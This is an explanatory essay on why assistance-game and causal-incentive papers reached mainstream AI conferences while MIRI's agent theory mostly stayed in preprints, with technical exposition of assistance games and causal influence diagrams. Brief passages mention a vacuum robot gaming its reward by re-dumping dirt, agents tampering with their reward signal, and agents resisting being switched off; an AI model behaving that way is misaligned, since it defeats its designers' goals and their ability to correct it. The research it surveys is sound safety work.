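# Why Causal Incentive Analysis and Assistance Games Were Published at Mainstream AI Conferences and MIRI's Agent Theory Mostly Was Not

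## Two bodies of formal safety theory and where each was published

AI safety research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and that people can still correct. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it and measure what goes wrong. A smaller part, formal safety theory, is mathematical. Theorists define an idealized agent, specify what it knows and what its goal is, and prove what it would do. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a survey by Kirchner and colleagues of the literature on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue its designers' goals. The survey found five clusters, one of them "foundational" work. That cluster includes agent foundations (formal theories of agency and decision-making) and causal incentives (the analysis of what an objective gives a system reason to do).

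From 2016, theorists at Berkeley, and later at DeepMind and Oxford, published their papers on assistance games and causal incentive analysis at the main conferences for machine learning (NeurIPS and ICML), general AI (AAAI and IJCAI) and reasoning under uncertainty (UAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations research was based, released most of its theory as technical reports, preprints and forum posts. Both groups worried that a capable agent with a slightly wrong objective would do harm and resist correction, and both responded with definitions and theorems.

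### The groups

MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote and argued about the risks of advanced AI, then in 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that examined MIRI closely in 2016, put its budget at about $2 million a year and described it as outside mainstream academia. Much of MIRI's work did not fit any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy found few people with the right background to judge it. A typical topic was logical uncertainty, which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it lacks the time to prove or refute.

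The central figure at the University of California, Berkeley is Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three others from Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, introduced what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. The same four then wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), about when a machine would let a person turn it off.

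The causal work grew out of conversations in 2019 between Carey and Tom Everitt of DeepMind, according to Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). They met at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre for large-scale risks, and discussed whether the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models could help with AI safety. According to FHI, the two founded a working group in late 2020, with members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group's tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and utilities. Its central paper is *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021).

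The two research communities overlapped. MIRI's website hosts Hadfield-Menell's slides on the cooperative game. Ramana Kumar, who wrote a theorem-proving paper with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein in 2015, later worked at DeepMind. There he co-wrote *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* with Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, a causal analysis of agents that interfere with their own reward signal. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists both MIRI's agent-foundations work and FHI as closed in 2024.

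### Utility, reward and the decision problems built on them

All of this theory starts from one picture of a rational agent. A utility function assigns a number to every way things could turn out, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since the agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility U of each outcome o by the probability that action a brings o about, and adds up the results:

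EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

An expected-utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest sum. Offered a certain utility of 10 or an even chance of 30 or nothing, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 15. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take in each situation, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

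Reward is utility paid out in instalments. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The value of a policy is the expected sum

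R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest value. Reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy by trial and error. Everything hangs on R, and people write bad reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its optimal policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

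In an MDP the agent sees the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. The agent receives only an observation, which depends on the state, and keeps a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. After action a and observation o, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The optimal policy is then a function of the belief. This makes POMDPs much harder to solve than MDPs, since there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states. The hidden part of the state need not be physical. In 2014 work that the Berkeley paper builds on, Fern and colleagues modelled a helper that can see everything except its user's goal.

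Andrew Ng and Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000 as the problem of finding the reward function that an actor in an MDP is optimizing, given measurements of the actor's behaviour over time. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. IRL algorithms therefore add assumptions. Some pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Others treat the actor as a noisy expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so that a few mistakes do not ruin the inference.

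### What a venue certifies

In AI, unlike most sciences, conferences matter more than journals. Authors submit full papers to the main track by a yearly deadline, reviewers grade them within weeks, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings, which count as formal publication. Acceptance means that a few reviewers, often with competing submissions of their own, found the paper new, apparently sound and of interest to that audience, but not that anyone checked every proof. The cooperative game paper and *Agent Incentives* both leave proofs to supplementary material, which conference reviewers need not read. Flawed proofs do get published. Everitt and colleagues offer what they call the first correct proof that a well-known graphical test for useful information cannot be improved on, a result Nielsen and Jensen had tried to prove in 1999.

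Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lighter review. Many do not count as formal publication, so authors can often submit the same paper to a main track later. Journals have no yearly deadline and give reviewers more time and authors more pages, but they take a long time to publish a paper.

A preprint server such as arXiv certifies much less, because volunteer moderators screen submissions but nobody referees them. *Logical Induction*, MIRI's best-known paper, was one of 9,869 submissions to arXiv in September 2016. There were 40,363 in September 2026, an increase that Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes partly to AI tools. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited how often each person can submit, at first to two papers a month according to telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog. Readers have to judge a preprint's merit from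 the paper itself or from what other researchers say about it.

Forum posts don't go through a gatekeeper of that sort, and readers review them in the comments. The main venue, the Alignment Forum, opened in October 2018, according to *AI Alignment Forum*. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 and, as its name shows, first served MIRI's agent foundations work.

The founders of a planned alignment research journal criticise each of these venues in *An alignment journal features and policies*. They argue that machine learning conferences favour short-term capabilities over long-term conceptual understanding and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. They also say that workshops filter poorly and do little for a career, and that only the most popular work on forums and preprint servers gets deep expert review. The founders have a journal to promote, but their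 complaint about conferences matches what happened to MIRI's theory fairly well.

### Ten papers

In 2016 MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought most noteworthy. Only Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, about a computer proof system that reasons about itself, had appeared at a conference, one on theorem proving. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* were arXiv preprints, a paper by Vadim Kosoy was an unpublished draft, and the result on logical induction had not been written up. MIRI chose the five to show its best work, but it leaned towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, so they are not a random sample.

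*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented the last result later that year. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), followed. The table also includes papers from the other two groups, among them *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists under UAI.

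| Paper | Year | Authors' institutions | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 2015 | MIRI, Cambridge | Interactive Theorem Proving, proceedings |
| Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, *Inductive Coherence* | 2016 | MIRI | arXiv preprint |
| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2016 | MIRI | arXiv preprint |
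| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Logical Induction* | 2016 | MIRI | arXiv preprint, last revised December 2020 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | UC Berkeley | NeurIPS, poster |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 2017 | UC Berkeley | IJCAI, main track |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* | 2017 | MIRI | Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science |
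| Everitt and colleagues, *Agent Incentives* | 2021 | DeepMind, Oxford, Toronto, Vector Institute | AAAI, technical track on philosophy and ethics of AI |
| Everitt and colleagues, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* | 2021 | Australian National University, DeepMind | *Synthese*, a philosophy journal |
| Carey and Everitt, *Human Control* | 2023 | Oxford, DeepMind | UAI |

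A NeurIPS poster is a full main-track paper; most accepted papers there are posters.

Citation counts add little to this comparison. Scopus, a commercial index built mainly on journals and proceedings, lists 50 citations of the reward-tampering article by Everitt and colleagues but has no comparable entry for a paper that exists only as a preprint. The compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, collected counts from Google Scholar, which does cover preprints. They warn that citations at best measure how much discussion a paper gets. Papers that also bear on near-term topics such as autonomous vehicles have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings, so a high count may reflect the subject more than the theory.

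The table also shows that the difference was one of degree. MIRI had its theorem-proving paper, its 2017 proceedings paper, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision-theory paper by Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares that was available by 2017 and formally published in 2020. The other groups also used workshops, preprints and forum posts. *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at an AAAI workshop in February 2017 as well as at IJCAI. *Agent Incentives* merges two earlier preprints, and the same researchers had presented related work at a 2019 safety workshop. Everitt, Carey and colleagues summarized their research in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, posted to the forum community that MIRI also wrote for, and the working group later ran a series there that included *Incentives from a causal perspective* by Everitt, Fox and colleagues. For these groups, a workshop paper or preprint often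 led to a main-track paper, whereas *Logical Induction* went through five arXiv versions in four years and only its short version reached a proceedings.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

The two bodies of work differ in several ways at once. The cooperative game paper had a standard formalism, an algorithm, an experiment and a Berkeley affiliation, so its acceptance alone cannot show which of these mattered. Separating the possible explanations requires cases where one feature is present and another is missing.

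Perhaps reviewers favor formalisms they already know. POMDPs and influence diagrams have decades of literature behind them, while MIRI often had to invent its own mathematical objects. If that is the reason, a safety problem worked out in two notations should fare better in the familiar one, and a MIRI paper in standard notation should be accepted. Reviewers may also favor algorithms that can be run and tested. The Berkeley researchers derived an approximate algorithm and tested it in a small navigation game. If this matters, a paper with theorems and no experiments should struggle even when it comes from DeepMind.

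If closeness to machine learning explains where this work was published, MIRI's papers should appear in logic, theorem proving and philosophy venues, where results about self-referential proof are common. MIRI's few formal publications did appear in such venues. The causal papers should do best when they treat the agent as a trained system.

Framing might matter more than content in getting a paper accepted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate their game by the long-term future of humanity and by self-driving cars and personal assistants, and Everitt and colleagues pair their safety example with a university's grade predictor. If this framing got the papers accepted, reviewers should be less receptive to the same theorem when it is presented as a defence against superintelligence. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in their introduction, so the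 subject cannot have been completely taboo.

A researcher's institution or sponsor could affect publication in two ways. Reviewers may trust work from a famous institution, although many conferences hide authors' names from them. Or universities and corporate laboratories may produce publishable papers because students need them to graduate and supervisors know how to write them. If either explanation is right, MIRI researchers with university co-authors should have had more success at mainstream conferences than MIRI researchers alone, and a similar theory from an unknown nonprofit should have had little success there.

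MIRI may also not have tried to publish its work at mainstream conferences. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most results internal unless there was a specific reason to release them. If its own choice explains the gap, there should be few submissions and few rejections, and the gap should widen after that date. But all five MIRI papers in the table date from 2015 to 2017, and three of them appeared only on arXiv. The 2018 policy cannot account for those years, so for this explanation to hold, MIRI must already have been reluctant to submit.

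## Assistance games

In the mid-2010s, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gave safety researchers an obvious plan for getting an AI system to pursue human goals. Lawrence Chan, first author of a 2019 paper on assistance games, describes the plan in *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*. Researchers would collect a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, run IRL on it to recover a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI system to maximize that function. Chan calls this sketch very naive, and researchers at the time saw many problems with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their 2016 game to remove two problems with IRL itself.

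### Two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that uses IRL to infer a person's reward function and then maximizes it takes on the person's desires as its own. If it inferred from the person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would want coffee too. On Daniel Filan's AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell imagined such a robot copying a whole morning routine, washing its own face and then trying to drink the coffee. The person would rather find the coffee ready. The designer can easily fix this flaw by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximize the human's reward. The robot then uses what it learns only to work out what that reward is.

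The other flaw is that IRL treats observed behaviour as optimal for the task at hand, as if the person were alone. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are, and says what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does and makes a few bad cups. Standard IRL can't account for this, because it would treat the teacher's detours as mistakes or as evidence of strange preferences. It also misinterprets instructions. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that if a person describes a goal in words, IRL treats the description as a demonstration of how to talk.

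### The game

The Berkeley researchers' answer was a Markov decision process with a second actor in it. An assistance game, as they defined it in 2016, is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and both players' actions. Θ is a set of reward parameters, and each θ in Θ specifies one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), from a family that both players know. P₀ is the joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

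The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. The human observes θ and the robot does not, but the robot knows P₀ and so starts with a prior belief about θ. At each step both players see the state and choose their actions, and each then sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and θ never changes. The robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the rewards, from which it could often infer θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

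The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither is written into the reward function. The robot's reward depends on θ, which it cannot see, so it benefits from information about θ. The human's reward includes whatever the robot does later, so the human can benefit by giving up some reward now to make θ clearer. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but employees have desires of their own, whereas the robot in an assistance game can act against the human's interest only because it does not know θ. *The Off-Switch Game* also relies on the robot's ignorance of θ.

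The closest earlier model came from Fern and colleagues, whose *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2014. Only the user's goal is hidden in this model, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a special case of their game, with θ standing for the goal. Fern and colleagues made the user part of the environment, acting by a fixed rule whatever the helper does, so the user has no reason to teach the helper. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human is a player who anticipates the robot's response.

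That changes how the robot should read what it sees. After the human takes action aᴴ, the robot updates its belief b by

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

where πᴴ is the human's policy. The evidence in an action depends on what the human would have done with other goals, a dependence on the entire policy that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) singles out as distinctive of assistance games. Someone who reaches for the bread has told the robot nothing if every recipe starts with bread.

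The 2016 paper called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, researchers later changed the name because "cooperative" in game theory already described games in which players can make binding agreements. Hadfield-Menell uses "assistance game" for a wider class and regards the 2016 game as its simplest case, with one human, one robot and a reward that never changes.

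### Reducing two players to one

A team of actors who see different things faces a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. These problems are very hard to solve because each actor has to reason about what the others have seen and what they believe about it. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that the general problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

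Assistance games are easier to solve because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper shows that any assistance game can therefore be reduced to a POMDP with a single actor and |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, there is a policy in the POMDP that earns the same sum of discounted rewards.

The proof, which Hadfield-Menell sets out in his Berkeley doctoral thesis, adapts a method that Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013. It introduces a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, a table listing an action for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator can reproduce any robot policy, because the robot knows nothing that the coordinator doesn't. It can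 also reproduce any human policy, because once the public history is fixed, a human policy is a table from θ to actions. The human and the robot can also each work out privately what the coordinator would tell them, so they can carry out any plan the coordinator could make.

In an assistance game, the coordinator's hidden state includes only the world state and θ, whereas in a general Dec-POMDP it must also include each actor's whole history of observations, which grows with every step. A game with 100 world states and ten possible values of θ therefore has 1,000 hidden states, however long it lasts.

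The theorem also shows that the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ, not how it arrived at that belief. The coordinator and the robot have the same belief about θ, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and that belief, with the human also using θ. The belief is a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant to the decision. This justifies a large family of approximate methods that track only the belief.

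Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduction gives the coordinator a large number of options. At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules for the human and one of the robot's actions. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, that makes 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options. The theorem also assumes that both players follow one plan, as if they had agreed on it before the human learned θ. The researchers called programming both actors this way "clearly infeasible in reality" and left the question of how two independent actors coordinate for future work.

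### Paperclips and staples

In much robot training, a person demonstrates a task and then the robot does it alone. The Berkeley researchers modelled this as an assistance game with a learning phase and a deployment phase, and used a small example to show that an expert demonstration is not always the best one.

A human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. At first the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees the choice and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Making 50 of each produces more items in total, so it is better when the human values the two about equally.

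Suppose the human demonstrates like an expert working alone. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. The expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A robot that uses IRL and assumes it is watching an expert can act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief, because reward is linear in θ (Theorem 2 in the paper). After seeing two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixture. After seeing two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. After seeing one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes the mixture, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

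A human who knows how this robot will respond is really choosing among three totals.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Human's part | Robot's part | Total | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making only staples is worth more than making the mixture when 92(1 − θ) > 51, or θ < 41/92 ≈ 0.446. Making only paperclips is worth more than the mixture when 92θ > 51, or θ > 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these thresholds the human should make one of each, although an expert working alone would do that only at exactly θ = 0.5.

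At θ = 0.49, the human gives up 0.02 of immediate reward by making one of each, worth 1, instead of two staples, worth 1.02. In return, the robot makes a mixture worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. The robot has no reason to change its responses either. If the human makes one of each, the robot now infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and the mean is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers a mean of about 0.22 and is even more confident in making staples. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's.

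This example proves the paper's Theorem 3, that in some games the best reply to a robot that expects an expert is to stop behaving like one. The gain here is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot earn 69 together, and the teacher and the robot earn about 69.27. But even a robot that knew θ from the start would bring the total to only about 69.28. The paper advised designers to expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they earn less reward, and so to break the assumption on which IRL algorithms depend.

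### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching matters in a larger problem by simulating a robot that moves around a grid. The reward at each square depends on its distance from a few fixed points, called features, and θ gives the weight of each feature, positive or negative. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot from the middle of the map while the robot observes. In the second half, the robot starts at a random position and moves by itself.

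Searching every possible pair of policies, which was possible with the office supplies, would take too long here. The researchers used an approximation. When reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot running IRL tries to reproduce the feature totals it saw in the demonstration. The human should therefore show a path τ whose feature totals φ(τ) look like those that good behaviour under the true θ would produce on average, φ_θ. Their rule picks the path that maximizes

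φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the way, and the second is a penalty for a misleading demonstration. The parameter η sets their relative weight, and the researchers tuned it beforehand by cross-validation.

The expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that square is. In the paper's illustration, the instructive path visits both of the map's high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward is much more accurate.

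The main experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. The robot always ran maximum-entropy IRL, a standard noisy-expert algorithm. The main measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot acted on its estimate instead of the true θ. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure (p < .0001). The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart, but Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists the numbers.

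| Demonstration | Regret, 3 features | Error in θ, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in θ, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, the teacher removes nearly all of the regret. With 10, regret falls by about three quarters even though the robot's estimate of θ hardly improves, so the robot can apparently act fairly well without recovering the reward function.

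A follow-up varied how competent the robot expects the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. Expecting perfect behaviour is also a problem, because many values of θ have the same perfect path and the human cannot signal which one is right.

The experiment had no human participants. The "human" was a program that knew which learning algorithm the robot was running and chose its actions to get the best result from it. The experiment therefore shows how much an informed teacher could gain, but not whether real users teach this way. Still, the paper had the hypothesis, baseline, factorial design and significance test that a machine learning reviewer would look for.

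### A faster algorithm

POMDP solvers work backwards from the last step, using the Bellman update to compute the value of each plan from the values of the plans that could follow it. In the 2016 reduction, the solver had to try every decision rule the human might use, and there were so many that only very small games could be solved exactly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, ICML 2018), whose co-authors included Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, removed this obstacle.

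Malik and colleagues noticed that it doesn't have to. A plan σ for the robot consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each thing the human might do. While evaluating σ, the solver already knows how the robot will respond to each human action. The human knows θ and has nothing to guess. So the solver can simply compute the human's best action:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

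where the sum runs over next states s′ and α_σ(s, θ) is the value of following σ from state s when the reward parameter is θ. The number of actions the solver has to consider falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, and the researchers proved that the resulting robot policy is still optimal.

They tested it on a cooking game in which the human wants a particular recipe but cannot say which. At each step, each player prepares one ingredient or nothing, and both score 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, finding the optimal policy took the following times.

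| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. The change also removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. Instead of taking the maximum over the human's actions, the solver can average over the actions the human is likely to take, provided their probabilities depend on how valuable each action is.

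The solutions to these larger games included signals that nobody had programmed. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, the only ingredient that the sandwich lacks. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the dish is not soup. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot inferred the recipe from that, the pair failed up to half the time.

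Malik and colleagues also trained robots on one model of human behavior and tested them with humans who followed another. Teams with a teaching human made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the human was only noisily rational. When the human acted as if alone, the rate was about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a noisily rational one. In a pilot study with real people, which they described as very preliminary, they found some encouraging signs that people teach when they work with a robot.

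### Agreeing on a code

Doing nothing means "sandwich" only if the robot interprets it that way. The 2016 paper mentioned this difficulty in a footnote, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that two policies can be best responses to each other and still be worse than another pair. In his example, a robot has to decide whether to enter an area with lava. Half the possible humans like lava and half hate it, but in the training area lava makes no difference, and several routes are equally good. If the human picks among those routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. The human has no reason to choose differently because the robot ignores the choice, so neither can do better by changing policy alone.

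The human and the robot would do better with a code in which one route means "I like lava" and another means "I hate lava". The opposite code works just as well, but if the human uses one code and the robot expects the other, they will get the wrong result every time.

Filan raised a more extreme version in the AXRP interview. If the human's actions include typing, one solution is for the human to write out the reward function and let the robot do everything else. Hadfield-Menell replied that codes like this carry a huge amount of information but are very brittle, since nothing limits how badly the robot can behave if the human and robot use different codes. Imitation carries less information, but it depends only on people doing roughly what they want. The cooking game is fairly safe because the human's signals also have to help make the dinner.

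People's ability to express their goals is limited too, if only because nobody can think through every situation a system might face. Hadfield-Menell said this was one of the paper's motivations, but probably "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". This is one participant's recollection six years later, but it suggests that the authors considered reviewers when choosing which reasons to print.

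*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, 2019) soon dropped another assumption, that the human knows θ from the start. In this paper, the human finds out what is rewarding by trying things. A visitor who has never had tea or coffee may choose tea on the first morning, and a robot would be wrong to conclude from this that the visitor prefers tea. How the two players come to coordinate remained an open question for longer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and others, ICML 2026), which Russell co-authored, presents what it calls the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the players repeat many times. It measures success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

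### Assistance against reward learning

Most systems that learn from human feedback use a simpler scheme, reward learning, in which the robot first learns a reward function and then optimizes it. Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, argued against separating these steps in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In an assistance game, a single policy both learns and acts, so the robot can choose what to learn and when based on what it needs to do.

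"Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie while its owner is at work and cannot say which filling to use. An assistive robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later. It asks how to dispose of spoiled ingredients only if some turn out to be spoiled. A robot that has to learn the whole reward function before it acts cannot postpone these questions.

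Shah and colleagues got these results with the human as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues had done in 2014. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP and doesn't have to agree on a code with the human, but the human no longer has a reason to teach. Several later papers use this version. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) follows its definitions in a game where the assistant learns the true reward function only after a delay and has to keep its options open until then. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant advises a person and has to infer both their biases and their reward function. The much larger *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces its approach to Fern, Hadfield-Menell and Shah and their colleagues.

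## Causal incentive analysis

In an assistance game, the machine's objective is the human's reward, whatever that is. Most systems in use have objectives that their designers could measure more easily, such as clicks or prediction accuracy. Causal incentive analysis starts from an objective of this kind and a diagram of how the agent's choices affect the world. From the arrows alone, an analyst can work out which facts an optimal agent might respond to and which parts of the world it might gain by influencing, without knowing how the agent works inside or what the probabilities are.

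### Joining two kinds of diagram

Decision analysts have long drawn choices as influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in the 1980s. The diagrams have nodes for uncertain facts, decisions and utilities. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker knows that fact when choosing. The diagrams were meant to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead assumed that a trained system already chooses well and used the diagram to predict what it will do.

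An ordinary influence diagram has to give the right probabilities, but its arrows need not show what causes what. Carey's thesis gives a small example of why this matters. An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and utility is W + D. Someone could also draw utility as 2 × D, with no arrow from W. Both diagrams predict the same results for every policy, but if W really affects utility, the agent gains by influencing W, and only the diagram with the arrow shows this.

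Judea Pearl's structural causal models represent cause and effect by using a function to set each variable from the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and an exogenous variable, a random input that stands for everything the model leaves out. To find out what would happen if someone forced X to take the value x, written do(X = x), the analyst replaces X's function with the constant x and recomputes everything downstream. The analyst can also nest these questions. Let X_d be the value X would take if the decision were d. Then U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed the decision the agent actually made.

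Everitt and three co-authors applied causal influence diagrams to AI incentives in a 2019 preprint. They defined an "intervention incentive" on any variable the agent would benefit from being able to set, and an "observation incentive" on any variable it would benefit from seeing. In a 2020 workshop paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that these definitions include things the agent cannot do. Under them, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. The paper added two concepts that account for the agent's abilities. The 2021 AAAI paper kept all four and gave the 2019 pair their older names from decision analysis, value of control and value of information.

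The combined model is a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), which the statistician Philip Dawid had proposed less formally in 2002. It is the tuple

M = ⟨G, E, F, P⟩

In a SCIM, G is a causal influence diagram, an acyclic graph with three kinds of node. Structure nodes are ordinary facts about the world, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes hold the numbers the agent maximizes and have no outgoing arrows. E contains an exogenous variable for each node, and P gives the probabilities of those variables. F contains a function for every node except the decisions. The agent supplies the missing functions by choosing a policy, which turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model to which the analyst can apply do(X = x). The 2021 theorems cover models with one decision, which is enough for a predictor or for a single choice of policy in a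 Markov decision process.

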